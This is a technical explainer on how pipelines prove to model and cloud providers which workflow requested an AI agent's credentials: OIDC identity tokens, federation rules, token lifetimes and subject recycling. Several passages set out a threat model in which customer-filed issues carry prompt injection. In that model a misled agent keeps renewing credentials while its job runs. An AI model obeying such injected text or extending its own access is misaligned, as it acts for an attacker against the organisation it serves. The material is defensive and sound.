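# Proving Which Pipeline Requested an AI Agent's Credentials: Workload Identity, Federation and Build Provenance

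## Why it matters which pipeline asked for an agent's credentials

Software teams automate routine work with pipelines, which are sequences of jobs that build, test or release a program. Many teams now also use pipelines to start AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. An agent needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that other services require before they act on a request. A workload identity identifies running software instead of a person. It lets a service decide on a request based on which software sent it. Without it, the service could only check that the sender held the right key.

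Many pipelines run on GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub defines a workflow as an automated process described by a file in the repository, which is a project's shared store of code and its history. An event, such as a new issue, a scheduled time or a person's request, starts the workflow, and each execution is called a run. A run consists of one or more jobs, and each job executes on a runner, a machine provided by either GitHub or the organisation. The steps of a job are scripts or actions, which are reusable packages of code that a workflow calls by name and that outside authors often write.

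Agents in such workflows are no longer unusual. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GitHub's code search returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. Each action lets a workflow start that company's coding agent. The search counted files, so it doesn't show how often the workflows run or how much access their agents have.

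### The nightly agent and its three credentials

Suppose a workflow called nightly-agent.yml, on the main branch of the repository example-org/reports, starts an agent every night. The agent reads the issues customers have filed, calls a language model to interpret them and writes a report to cloud storage. It needs a credential for each of these tasks.

- To read the issues it uses a token named GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a fresh one at the start of every job, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow and lets it expire when the job finishes. The author of the workflow can narrow it further, to reading issues and nothing else.
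- To call the model it needs a credential for the model provider's API, the interface through which programs send requests. Whoever holds this credential can send requests at example-org's expense. It has usually been a permanent key. In June 2026 Anthropic made a short-lived replacement generally available, which it describes in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Each workload can have a service account (an account for software) with its own roles and audit log, where before several workloads might share one key.
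- To save the report it needs a credential for the storage service, and here a great deal depends on the role behind it. Google's object-creator role carries the right to create objects but not to delete or overwrite them, according to *Storage API IAM policy definitions*, a file of Google's role descriptions. A broader role in Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage*, the legacy bucket owner, also permits overwriting, deleting and listing. The nightly agent only ever adds a file, so the narrower role is enough.

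GitHub runs the workflow, so it can issue the first of these credentials without outside proof of which workflow is asking. The model provider and the storage service only receive a request over the internet, and they have to determine whether nightly-agent.yml sent it.

### A permanent key in the pipeline

For years the usual solution was a shared secret. An administrator creates a key at the cloud provider and copies it into GitHub's secret store, and the workflow presents the key on every run. GitHub's documentation page *OpenID Connect* describes this practice and how to replace it. The key works for anyone who has a copy, so a storage service that receives it cannot tell whether it came from nightly-agent.yml, another workflow in the same repository, an administrator's laptop or a thief.

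*Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) describes further practical weaknesses of stored keys in continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipelines. Teams often give the keys broader access than the job needs. They reuse one key across branches and repositories, which makes it hard to trace an action back to its origin, and they have to replace keys by hand.

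On March 14, 2025, attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files a proposed change touches. The altered action copied the secrets of any workflow that called it into that workflow's log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. The security advisory in OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025) reports that over 23,000 repositories were affected. In its alert, *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed access keys, GitHub personal access tokens and private RSA keys among the exposed secrets and urged owners to replace all of them immediately.

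The attackers had got in with a long-lived key. SecurityWeek's *Compromised SpotBugs Token Led to GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack* (2025) reports that investigators at the security company Palo Alto Networks traced the incident to a personal access token, which lets its holder act as a particular GitHub user. A maintainer of SpotBugs, a separate open-source project, had put the token into a workflow in late November 2024 because of technical difficulties with a pipeline. Someone stole it on December 6, and it still worked on March 11, 95 days later. The attackers used it to get a second maintainer's token, and through that they reached the action that thousands of other projects called. The incident shows that a key placed in one workflow for one purpose can be taken and used elsewhere.

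Far fewer repositories leaked secrets than used the action. Raywood reports in *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens* that the security company Endor Labs found leaked secrets from 218 repositories. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked keys, counted 603 exposed secrets. Of these, 466 (77%) were temporary GitHub tokens, which are dangerous only until the job ends. The other 137 included keys for Amazon's cloud, credentials for the software registry DockerHub and personal access tokens, all of which can outlive the job that leaked them.

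That is good evidence for short-lived credentials, though it somewhat overstates how much they help. These attackers left the stolen secrets in logs and had to come back for them, which GitGuardian thinks made quick collection difficult. Expiry would not have hindered a thief who used the tokens while the job was still running.

Leaks of this kind are common well beyond pipelines. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) during 2025, 34% more than in the year before. Public commits grew by 43% over the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. Owners are slow to disable leaked keys. When GitGuardian retested a set of keys in January 2026 that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked.

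### A signed statement in place of the key

Alternatively, the pipeline can prove which workflow is running and receive a credential based on that proof. The proof is an identity token, a short signed statement about a running job in the OpenID Connect (OIDC) format. The identity issuer signs this token; for GitHub Actions, the issuer is GitHub's own token service. A credential issuer, such as a cloud or model provider, accepts the identity token and returns an access token, the short-lived credential that the agent uses.

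Each named field in an identity token is a claim. GitHub's documentation gives a complete example token, in which `repository` holds octo-org/octo-repo, `ref` holds the branch main and `event_name` holds the kind of event that started the run. Two other claims hold the issue and expiry times, which are 300 seconds apart. In a token for the nightly agent, `repository` would hold example-org/reports.

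Anyone could type out such a list, so a signature is needed to prove that it came from GitHub. GitHub has a pair of mathematically linked keys, and it keeps one private and publishes the other. It computes the signature from the token's text and the private key, then sends the text and signature together. Anyone can use the public key to check whether the signature matches the text, but not to produce a new signature. If someone changes the branch name or moves the expiry time by a second, the check fails. The storage service therefore doesn't need to share a secret with GitHub or example-org, and the administrator has no storage key to copy into the pipeline.

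A valid signature shows that GitHub wrote the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the sender is the job it describes. A thief who copies an identity token can present it until it expires, which is a good reason to limit its lifetime to minutes.

### Four questions that often run together

Even a genuine token, used by its rightful holder, proves less than people tend to assume. When the nightly agent requests storage access, an administrator might want to know four things about the request, and the token's claims are much better evidence for some of them than for others.

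| Question | Claims that bear on it | Their content in a nightly run |
|---|---|---|
| Which workflow is running? | `repository`, `workflow_ref` | example-org/reports; the path of nightly-agent.yml, on main |
| Which code does it run? | `sha`, `workflow_sha` | identifiers of commits in the repository |
| Who caused the run? | `event_name`, `actor` | "schedule"; the name of one account |
| Is the requested action wanted? | none | nothing |

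An identity token identifies which workflow is running. It provides clues about the code being run and what caused the run, but it does not show whether anyone wants the action.

Identifying the workflow is the easy part. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* defines `workflow_ref` as containing the workflow file's path and branch. If the token's signature is valid, anyone who trusts GitHub can accept this as proof of which workflow made the request.

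The code that a job ran is harder to establish. The claim `workflow_sha` identifies the exact version of the workflow file, but much of what a job executes lies outside that file, including the actions it calls, the packages it downloads and the agent program. In the tj-actions incident, attackers changed the action's existing version labels to point to malicious code. A workflow that called the action by its label then ran different code from the day before, although nobody had changed the workflow file. If such a run had requested an identity token, every claim in the token would have been true. Many projects were vulnerable to this, since only 30% of the references to the action in the commits that GitGuardian examined named a fixed commit instead of a movable label.

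The cause of a scheduled run is hard to identify. No person starts the nightly agent, yet its token still contains an `actor`. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that a user who changes the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled workflows, as does a user who revives a dormant workflow by editing its schedule. Removing that user from the organisation does not stop the runs, so the actor in tonight's token may be an employee who left example-org last year. The token has no claim identifying the customers whose issues the agent is about to read, although they will influence what it does far more than the actor will.

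Avirneni notes that OIDC tokens cannot express why a job requests access, so a service cannot tell from the token whether the action is wanted. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write more broadly in *AI Identity* that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A service can be sure that a known process is making the request and still have no assurance about what the process will do next.

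### Why an agent makes the gap wider

This matters less with an ordinary script. Suppose nightly-agent.yml ran a program that counted the open issues and saved the total. The program's author would have fixed every action in advance, so an administrator who had read the workflow and the program would know what the storage credential was for. Approving the workflow would be nearly the same as approving the write to storage.

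That shortcut doesn't work for an agent, because an agent chooses its actions during the run, partly based on what it reads. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes how the company isolates agents in its own product, distinguishes agents from older automation because they take in untrusted input, reason about it and make decisions at run time. GitHub's engineers therefore assume that an agent will try to read and write things it should not. In the nightly example, the agent's main input is untrusted, because any customer who can file an issue can include text that the agent may mistake for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

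Suppose this works one night. The run still comes from nightly-agent.yml on main, it started at the usual hour, and the workflow file is the one the administrator reviewed. The identity token is still valid, and a credential issuer that checks only the claims will grant the request. Such a run is a compromised caller, meaning that its claims are true but its agent is acting for someone else. The default layout of GitHub Actions makes this worse because everything in a job shares one trust domain, so an agent can reach secrets meant for other steps.

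The problem can also arise without an attacker. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so a review of its behaviour in one run is weak evidence of how it will behave in the next.

The identity token is still worth the effort. With a permanent key, a service cannot answer any of the four questions. With a token, it can reject every caller except nightly-agent.yml and give that workflow only the access it needs. If that access is Google's object-creator role, an agent misled by a malicious issue can add a false report to the bucket, but it cannot delete or overwrite reports from earlier nights. With the legacy bucket owner role, the agent could delete and overwrite them, even though the identity token would be the same.

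## Exchanging a pipeline's identity token for an agent's credential

Before nightly-agent.yml can exchange an identity token for a credential, an administrator at example-org has to configure which identity issuer each credential issuer trusts and what it grants. The model providers call this workload identity federation, or WIF. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the records the administrator creates. An issuer record holds the web address that identifies GitHub's token service. A federation rule lists the claims a token from this issuer must contain and the service account a matching workflow may use. OpenAI has the same parts under slightly different names and calls the rule a service account mapping.

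### The job requests an identity token

GitHub gives identity tokens only to jobs that have the permission `id-token: write`, which the workflow's author sets in the workflow file for the whole workflow or for a single job. Despite its name, the permission only lets a job request identity tokens and doesn't let it write to any resource.

For a job with this permission, GitHub puts the address of its token service in the runner's environment, along with a request token that authorizes the job to ask for an identity token. A step in the job sends the request token to that address and names an audience, the service that will receive the identity token. GitHub fills in the identity token's claims, signs the token and returns it.

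A token's audience limits which services should accept it. The nightly agent needs credentials from both the model provider and the storage service, so its job should request two identity tokens with different audiences. If the token meant for the model provider leaked, a storage service that checks the audience would refuse it.

### The standards behind the exchange

OpenID Connect defines the identity token as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a compact format for signed claims, with standard fields for the issuer, the subject (the workload the token describes) and the audience. The issuer publishes a configuration document with the location of its public keys for recipients to use.

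A pipeline can exchange its identity token for another company's credential through OAuth 2.0, the common framework for issuing access tokens. Two extensions of OAuth 2.0, both published as RFCs by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), cover this exchange. Anthropic uses RFC 7523, *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Client Authentication* (Jones, 2015), which lets a program request an access token by presenting a signed JWT. OpenAI uses RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which defines a more general way to trade one security token for another. A request under RFC 8693 must specify the type of token it contains, and the standard also covers a service that acts on someone else's behalf.

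For the nightly agent, the choice changes little except the field names. Anthropic expects the identity token in `assertion` and OpenAI expects it in `subject_token`. The standards also leave a lot undefined. Authlete's *RFC 8693 OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an article by a company that sells OAuth software, warns that RFC 8693 doesn't define details that a secure exchange needs. An administrator therefore has to read a provider's own documentation to find out what that provider checks.

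### What the credential issuer checks

The job sends the credential issuer the identity token and a few identifiers, such as the ID of the requested service account. These identifiers aren't secret, and OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* recommends storing them as ordinary variables. Anthropic's *WIF reference* gives an unusually detailed list of the checks that follow.

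- **Signature.** The token's header names the key that GitHub signed with, and Anthropic looks up the matching public key. It rejects unsigned tokens, and also methods in which one shared secret serves for both signing and checking.
- **Issuer.** The issuer claim must equal the registered address byte for byte, so an extra slash at the end is enough for a refusal. OpenAI ignores a trailing slash.
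- **Audience.** If the rule names an audience, the token must contain exactly that string.
- **Time.** The issue time must lie in the past and the expiry time in the future, with 30 seconds' allowance for clocks that disagree. Anthropic also refuses tokens whose whole lifetime exceeds a maximum, which is one hour unless the administrator changes it. GitHub's tokens last about five minutes.
- **Rule.** The token must meet every condition in the federation rule. Choosing those conditions is a subject of its own, but Anthropic rules out one bad choice by refusing to save a rule that tests nothing except the audience. A job picks its own audience, so such a rule would admit any workflow on GitHub.

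By default, Anthropic now accepts each GitHub identity token only once, recognizing it by the unique ID in its `jti` claim. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *WIF reference* didn't list this check, so a workflow written then may fail now if it resends the same token after a network error. An administrator can turn the check off, but only for an entire issuer, so turning it off for GitHub removes the protection from every rule that relies on GitHub. OpenAI offers a similar check for its coding agent Codex, but an administrator has to turn it on. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* doesn't list one among its checks for the API.

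An identity token that can be used only once is useless to anyone who finds it after the job has exchanged it. Single use doesn't help if a thief exchanges the token first, although the job's own attempt would then fail and leave a trace. It also doesn't protect the access token, which works for whoever holds it until it expires, unless the issuer ties it to a certificate or key.

OpenAI and Anthropic need GitHub's current public keys to check a token's signature, and both cache them. OpenAI keeps its copy for 600 seconds but fetches the keys sooner if a token names one it doesn't have. With Anthropic, exchanges can fail for up to a minute after a token issuer starts signing with a new key. Anthropic advises issuers to publish a new key at least 15 minutes before using it. Large hosted services usually do this already, but an organisation that runs its own issuer must make sure it does too.

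Because of the cache, OpenAI might also keep accepting signatures made with a stolen signing key for up to ten minutes after GitHub withdrew it. OpenAI doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the 600-second cache lifetime, unless someone clears the cache by hand. Both providers let administrators upload a copy of the keys instead, but that copy isn't refreshed automatically.

Whichever check fails, Anthropic returns status 401 with the message "Authentication failed". A more specific reply would let an outsider work out the rule by trial and error. The administrator can find the reason on the authentication history page of Anthropic's console. If a refused request left no entry there, Anthropic probably didn't recognise the rule's ID. In June these refusals returned status 400, so any script that still checks for 400 needs updating.

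### Which rule applies

Every workflow on GitHub gets its identity tokens from the same issuer, and an organisation may have dozens of rules for that issuer. The service that issues the agent's credential has to decide which rule to apply to a request, and Anthropic and OpenAI do this differently.

At Anthropic, the request names the rule, and Anthropic evaluates only that rule. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, uses the same design and explains that the rule's ID binds the exchange to one organisation even if another organisation trusts the same issuer, subject and audience. A job whose token satisfies two rules can still name whichever grants more, so a strict rule for nightly-agent.yml achieves little if the job's token also satisfies a looser rule elsewhere in the organisation.

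A request to OpenAI's API specifies the identity provider (OpenAI's term for the issuer record) and the service account. OpenAI then looks for enabled mappings between the two and issues a token only if exactly one matches. If several match, it refuses the request instead of combining their permissions. Several matches should be rare, because OpenAI allows only one mapping for each pair of provider and service account. Two workflows that need different conditions will therefore usually need different service accounts, which also keeps their activity separate in the logs.

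OpenAI's separate version for Codex is in beta, and OpenAI has to enable it for each customer. The caller names the rule, as at Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Codex federation rule reference*, each rule maps to exactly one account in the customer's ChatGPT workspace, either a service account or a person's. A service account is better for an unattended agent, because otherwise the agent acts under an employee's name.

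If everything matches, the credential issuer returns an access token with its lifetime and often a list of what it permits. An Anthropic token has, by default, the same permissions as an ordinary API key in the same workspace, including access to stored files. Since June Anthropic has also offered a narrower permission, `workspace:inference`, which covers little more than calling models, and the nightly agent needs nothing else from its model provider. OpenAI similarly lets the administrator limit a mapping's permissions, but a mapping that lists none gives the workflow every permission its service account has.

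### How long the access token lasts

Anthropic computes the lifetime from two numbers. One is the lifetime written in the federation rule, which can be anything from 60 seconds to 24 hours and is 3,600 seconds by default. The other is the time the identity token has left when the job presents it. The access token gets the smaller of the rule's lifetime and twice the remaining time, but never less than 60 seconds:

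access-token lifetime = max(60, min(rule lifetime, 2 × time left on the identity token))

Anthropic's *Use WIF with GitHub Actions* contains a sample workflow that fetches an identity token, installs Anthropic's client library and then runs a script. If the installation takes a minute, a 300-second identity token has 240 seconds left at the exchange. The access token then lasts twice that, 480 seconds, because this is less than the default of 3,600. If a slow installation leaves only 20 seconds, the access token lasts the minimum of 60 seconds, because twice 20 is 40. Even a new identity token yields only 600 seconds, so with GitHub as the issuer, the default and any other setting above 600 seconds never take effect.

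OpenAI is stricter. Its access tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token. OpenRouter applies the same principle with a 15-minute limit.

GitHub documents an action that exchanges a job's identity token for an access token from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure AD Access Token Lifetimes and Long-running PowerShell Scripts* (2023), Azure's access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, a range Microsoft chose so that renewals don't all arrive at once. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's pipeline service, a job immediately exchanges an identity token that lasts about five minutes for a longer-lived access token (Microsoft, 2025).

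| Time left on the identity token | Anthropic, 3,600-second rule | OpenAI API | Azure, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 600 seconds | at most 300 seconds | 60 to 90 minutes |
| 240 seconds | 480 seconds | at most 240 seconds | 60 to 90 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 60 seconds | at most 20 seconds | 60 to 90 minutes |

Some services issue tokens that last much longer. Spacelift's *Why does my GitHub OIDC token expire after 5 minutes* (2026) tells customers of that infrastructure-management service to exchange the five-minute token for one that lasts ten hours. Administrators therefore cannot rely on the term "short-lived" without asking for the exact lifetime.

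The cloud's access token can remain valid after the job ends, although GitHub describes it as valid only for a single job. The token expires at a set time, and the exchange includes no message to notify the credential issuer that the job has ended. If a job finishes five minutes after the exchange, it can leave behind an Azure token that works for another 55 minutes or more.

A token's lifetime also affects how quickly a correction takes effect. If an administrator tightens a Codex rule, tokens that OpenAI issued earlier can remain valid until they expire. Disabling the rule is faster because OpenAI then revokes those tokens.

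### Why a short lifetime doesn't limit a running job

A 480-second access token gives an attacker at most eight minutes if they copy it out of the job and have nothing else. An attacker who controls the job, or an agent inside it, can keep renewing access for as long as the job runs, because GitHub's token-request address stays valid for that time. Whenever the access token is about to expire, the attacker can request a new identity token and exchange it for a new access token.

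How long a compromised caller can keep obtaining new tokens depends on the runner. GitHub stops a job after six hours on the machines it hosts and after five days on machines an organisation provides itself. With Anthropic's 600-second tokens, 36 tokens back to back would cover six hours, and 720 would cover five days. The last token can outlive the job by up to ten minutes, so a compromised caller on a GitHub-hosted runner could hold model access for six hours and ten minutes. It could start again the following night if nobody noticed.

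Cutting the rule's lifetime to 60 seconds would barely change this, since the job would exchange tokens more often. A shorter time limit on the job does more. Keeping the request address and request token out of the agent's reach also does more, because an agent that can read both can renew its access without help from any other step.

Legitimate agents also need to renew their access tokens, and this can fail in the sample workflow because it writes the identity token to a file only once. Anthropic's client library reads that file each time it tries to renew, starting 120 seconds before the access token expires. If an attempt fails, the library keeps using the old access token, but from 30 seconds before expiry a failed attempt causes an error.

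If the exchange happens 60 seconds after the fetch and produces a 480-second access token, that token expires at 540 seconds. At 420 seconds the library tries to renew it. The identity token in the file expired two minutes earlier, and the job has already used it once, so Anthropic refuses it. At 510 seconds the library gives up, so an agent that needs ten minutes for its report stops after eight and a half. A developer who tested the workflow on a night with few issues would not have seen the problem.

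Anthropic recommends either fetching a new identity token regularly in the background or giving the library a function that fetches one from GitHub at each exchange. OpenAI's examples for GitHub use such a function. The function matters more with OpenAI because an access token obtained this way lasts at most five minutes. The Ruby version of OpenAI's library has a default renewal margin of 1,200 seconds, according to RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Auth::WorkloadIdentityAuth*. No token from a GitHub job lasts that long, so a team that uses this library should check how often its jobs perform the exchange.

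### When an old key takes precedence

Most teams that adopt federation already have a working agent with a stored API key, and they can keep using the key alongside federation. Anthropic presents this as a convenience because it lets a team move one workload at a time, but it also makes one mistake very easy.

Anthropic's library looks for credentials in a fixed order and uses the first one it finds. It checks for credentials written into the program, then for an API key or other stored token in the runner's environment, then for a configuration file specified in the environment, and only then for federation settings. If the administrator of nightly-agent.yml adds the federation settings but forgets to remove the API key, the library uses the key instead. The agent runs and the report arrives in the morning, so nothing in the output shows that the permanent key still reaches the runner every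 night.

The authentication history can reveal this, since a job that uses the old key performs no exchange. The guided set-up in Anthropic's console can too, because it waits up to 15 minutes for a successful exchange after creating the rule. If the test run succeeded but the console shows no exchange, a leftover key is a likely explanation. Anthropic's `ant auth status` command, run inside the workload, shows which credential the library would choose.

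Blanking the key instead of removing it causes a different failure, but at least a visible one. The empty value still takes its place in the library's credential lookup order, so the library tries to log in with an empty key and the run fails.

Other tools have their own orders of precedence, and they don't agree:

- OpenAI's client library also prefers a stored key to federation, as Defakto's *OpenAI Workload Identity Federation*, a tutorial by a workload-identity company, warns its readers.
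- When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code runs through Amazon's cloud, a stored workspace key overrides the job's AWS credentials, according to Anthropic.
- Codex does the reverse. If either of its two federation variables is present, it ignores stored keys and logins, so a half-finished migration produces an error instead of a silent return to the old key.

Codex's behaviour is safer for a team during a migration, although it can interrupt a working agent. With the other tools, Anthropic's recommended order is a good guide. The team sets up federation while the old key is still in place, removes the key from the pipeline's secrets and anywhere else that supplies it, confirms that the workload now uses the federated token, and then deletes the key at the provider. The last step is necessary because any copy made earlier would still work if the team only removed the key from GitHub's secret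 store.

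## Writing the rule that decides which workflow may ask

A valid signature shows only that some workflow on GitHub requested the token, so the federation rule has to distinguish nightly-agent.yml from every other workflow. Some of the claims the rule can test prove much more than others.

### What each claim establishes

The table below follows GitHub's definitions. An environment is a named target, such as production, that a repository's owner can protect with conditions like a required reviewer. A reusable workflow is a workflow file that other workflows call.

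| Claim | What a match establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `repository`, `repository_owner` | The current names of the repository and its owner | Whether someone else held those names last year |
| `repository_id`, `repository_owner_id` | The same repository and owner as before, whatever their names are now | The branch and the workflow |
| `ref` | The branch or tag that triggered the run | Which of the workflows on that branch is running |
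| `environment` | The job named this environment and met its conditions | Whether the environment has any conditions |
| `event_name` | The kind of event that started the run | Who was behind the event |
| `workflow_ref` | The path and branch of the workflow file | What the file contains |
| `workflow_sha` | The commit that the workflow file came from | The actions, packages and agent program it loads |
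| `job_workflow_ref` | The path of the reusable workflow that the job calls | What the calling workflow does in its other jobs |
| `actor` | The account that GitHub records as having started the run | Whether that person knows about it |
| `runner_environment` | Whether the runner belongs to GitHub or to the organisation | The condition of the machine |

The protection you get from matching on `workflow_ref` depends on who can commit to the branch. PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, written for projects that publish to the Python Package Index from a workflow, explains that one workflow file can't obtain a token in another file's name. But if someone renames a different file to `nightly-agent.yml`, its tokens look the same as the original's, except for claims that describe the state of the repository, such as the commit. Anyone who can commit freely can also change which events start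 the workflow.

A condition on `workflow_sha` would catch a changed workflow file, but the administrator would have to edit the rule at least every time the file changed. That makes the claim more useful in a log than in a rule. A condition on `event_name` needs less upkeep. The nightly agent runs on a schedule, so its rule can require `schedule`, as long as nobody on the team needs to start the workflow by hand. `actor` is a poor condition here because no person starts a scheduled run.

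Some credential issuers can test only some of these claims. For GitHub, AWS long relied on the subject and audience claims. In February 2026, AWS (2026) added conditions on some GitHub-specific claims. Its list now has ten claims, including `ref`, `repository_id`, `repository_owner_id` and `job_workflow_ref`, but it lacks `event_name`, `workflow_ref` and `runner_environment`. The list includes `workflow`, but that claim holds the workflow's display name, which two files in a repository can share.

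### How the subject changes from run to run

Every major cloud can check the subject claim, `sub`, and most rules depend on it. GitHub builds the claim from several facts about the run, and the last part varies.

| Run in example-org/reports | `sub` |
|---|---|
| A job on main, with no environment | `repo:example-org/reports:ref:refs/heads/main` |
| A job started by the tag v2, with no environment | `repo:example-org/reports:ref:refs/tags/v2` |
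| A pull-request job, with no environment | `repo:example-org/reports:pull_request` |
| Any job that names the environment agents | `repo:example-org/reports:environment:agents` |

The environment takes precedence over everything else. If a developer adds one to nightly-agent.yml, it replaces the branch in `sub`, and the next run fails any rule that expects the branch there. Anthropic lists this kind of mismatch as the most common GitHub-side cause of a failed exchange. To require both, a rule can test `sub` for the environment and `ref` for the branch.

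Outsiders usually can't obtain a token with the pull-request subject. A pull request proposes a change to a repository, and outsiders normally send theirs from a fork, their own copy of the repository. According to PyPI, a run started from a fork's pull request cannot retrieve an identity token from the original repository. A pull-request run that does get a token therefore normally comes from somebody who can already push to the reports repository.

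The exception is the event `pull_request_target`, which runs a workflow with the original repository's privileges. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8, 2025 these runs would always take their workflow file and reference from the default branch. Outsiders can therefore no longer trigger an outdated, vulnerable workflow file on an old branch. But `ref` can now hold main even when an outsider's pull request started the run. A condition on `event_name` excludes such runs.

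Administrators can also choose which claims GitHub puts into `sub`. For a cloud like AWS, which can't test `workflow_ref` separately, example-org could have GitHub add that claim to `sub`. A custom template replaces the whole default string, so the administrator should add the matching condition at the cloud provider first. A template set for the whole organisation affects only the repositories that opt in to it.

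In March 2026 GitHub began letting organisations define their own claims in identity tokens. Many organisations label their repositories with custom properties, such as a business unit or a data classification. GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* explains that administrators can select which properties to include in the tokens. If example-org selects `data_classification`, identity tokens for every repository with a value for that property include the claim `repo_property_data_classification`. One rule can then cover all repositories that handle customer data, including those created later, without anyone maintaining a list.

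A property describes a repository, so a rule that checks only the property admits every branch and workflow in every repository with that value. Another organisation could define a property with the same name and value, so the rule should also require a specific owner ID.

### Exact values and wildcards

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, compares the whole subject string and supports no wildcards in its standard federated credentials, so an administrator has to create a separate credential for each branch or environment. A more flexible type, still in preview, accepts patterns. AWS offers both exact matching with `StringEquals` and pattern matching with `StringLike`, where an asterisk stands for any text.

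The position of the asterisk determines which workflows a rule allows. `repo:example-org/reports:*` covers every branch, tag, environment and pull request of one repository, while `repo:example-org/*` covers every repository the organisation owns. Without the slash before the asterisk, the second pattern would also match an unrelated organisation called example-org-2.

An administrator can easily create the broader kind of rule by accident. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* describes a form that asks for an organisation, a repository and a branch. Only the organisation is compulsory, and AWS fills a blank repository or branch field with a wildcard.

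### Five rules and five runs

Suppose the administrator is considering five rules for the nightly agent's access to storage:

- **Whole organisation:** `sub` matches `repo:example-org/*`.
- **Whole repository:** `sub` matches `repo:example-org/reports:*`.
- **Exact branch:** `sub` equals `repo:example-org/reports:ref:refs/heads/main`.
- **Branch and workflow file:** the exact-branch condition applies, and `workflow_ref` must equal `example-org/reports/.github/workflows/nightly-agent.yml@refs/heads/main`.
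- **Environment with required reviewers:** `sub` equals `repo:example-org/reports:environment:agents`, and GitHub holds any job that names this environment until a reviewer approves it.

Besides the nightly agent, three runs might ask for the credential: a pull-request run in reports, a run of the tests.yml workflow on main, and a workflow run in a different repository, example-org/website. We assume that every job is allowed to request identity tokens and asks for the right audience. For the environment rule, we also assume that the team has added the environment to nightly-agent.yml.

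| Rule | Nightly agent on main | Pull-request run | tests.yml on main | Workflow in website | Nightly agent after reading hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole organisation | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted |
| Whole repository | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
| Exact branch | Admitted | Refused | Admitted | Refused | Admitted |
| Branch and workflow file | Admitted | Refused | Refused | Refused | Admitted |
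| Environment with required reviewers | Admitted once approved | Only if it names the environment and a reviewer approves | Only if it names the environment and a reviewer approves | Refused | Admitted once approved |

The exact-branch rule allows tests.yml to request the credential that writes the reports. Test workflows often install dozens of packages from outside the organisation, and a malicious package among them could obtain that credential. Specifying the permitted workflow file in the rule as well removes that risk.

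The environment rule depends heavily on the reviewer. Any job in the repository can name the environment, so the reviewer has to notice that tonight's request comes from tests.yml. A reviewer also has to be available every night. The reviewer decides before the job starts, so they cannot consider the contents of the issues the agent will read.

All five rules treat the nightly agent the same way before and after it reads hostile text. A more detailed rule would too, because no claim in the token depends on what a customer wrote in an issue. Tokens from two different nights differ in their run number, times and unique ID, and often in their commit, but no condition on those values can show whether the agent has been misled.

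A narrow rule still reduces the number of ways to reach the credential. Under the whole-organisation rule, a weakness in any workflow of any repository is enough to expose it. If the rule names the branch and the file, the team can concentrate on protecting one workflow.

### When a name changes hands

The five rules identify example-org by its name, and names on GitHub can change owners. If an organisation renames or deletes its account, others can take the old name after a waiting period. Until 2026 the default subject contained only names, so a new owner who created a repository called reports could get tokens with the old subject. Any cloud rule that still trusted that subject would accept them. The OpenID Connect specification forbids issuers from ever reassigning a subject.

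Microsoft's *Mutable subjects in federated identity credentials* (2026) calls the problem subject recycling. It is most likely when a rule remains in place after its workload is gone, for example when a team shuts down a project and deletes the repository but forgets the cloud role that trusted it.

Tal Skverer, a researcher at the security company Astrix, reported the weakness to GitHub in February 2025. To find out how common it was, Skverer (2026), in *Sub:jugation*, examined the AWS and Azure identities that trusted GitHub's issuer in the cloud environments Astrix monitors. He checked whether anyone on GitHub still held the owner's name in each subject condition. In AWS, 14% of the names were free to register, as were 24% in Azure. On average, more than 12 cloud identities trusted a repository under each deleted name, although the abstract of his conference talk, fwd:cloudsec's *Sub:jugation*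 (2026), gives 10 to 12.

Skverer read real rules, so this is strong evidence that teams forget to remove them. However, the percentages are shares of owner names, not of cloud identities, and Skverer doesn't publish the totals behind them. The sample also consists of environments monitored by a company that sells a product for finding forgotten identities.

His estimate of what an outsider could discover is less certain. Over six months he found about 28,000 public workflows that request identity tokens and confirmed that about 10,000 of them use the tokens to reach a major cloud. Roughly 13% of those 10,000 displayed the cloud identity's identifier in plain text. About 60 owner names disappeared each month, so he estimates that eight identities a month were exposed (13% of 60). This assumes that abandoned projects display identifiers as often as active ones, and it doesn't establish that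 the cloud roles still existed.

The code-hosting service GitLab and the cloud infrastructure tool HCP Terraform had the same weakness. GitLab now refuses to issue a token if the project's path once belonged to a different project that someone deleted or renamed. It also lets a project use a permanent project ID instead of its path in the token's subject.

### GitHub's first fix and its replacement

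GitHub's solution was to add permanent IDs to the subject. The format it announced on April 23, 2026 joins each name to its ID with a hyphen. In GitHub's example, the repository my-repo of the user octocat became `repo:octocat-123456/my-repo-456789`.

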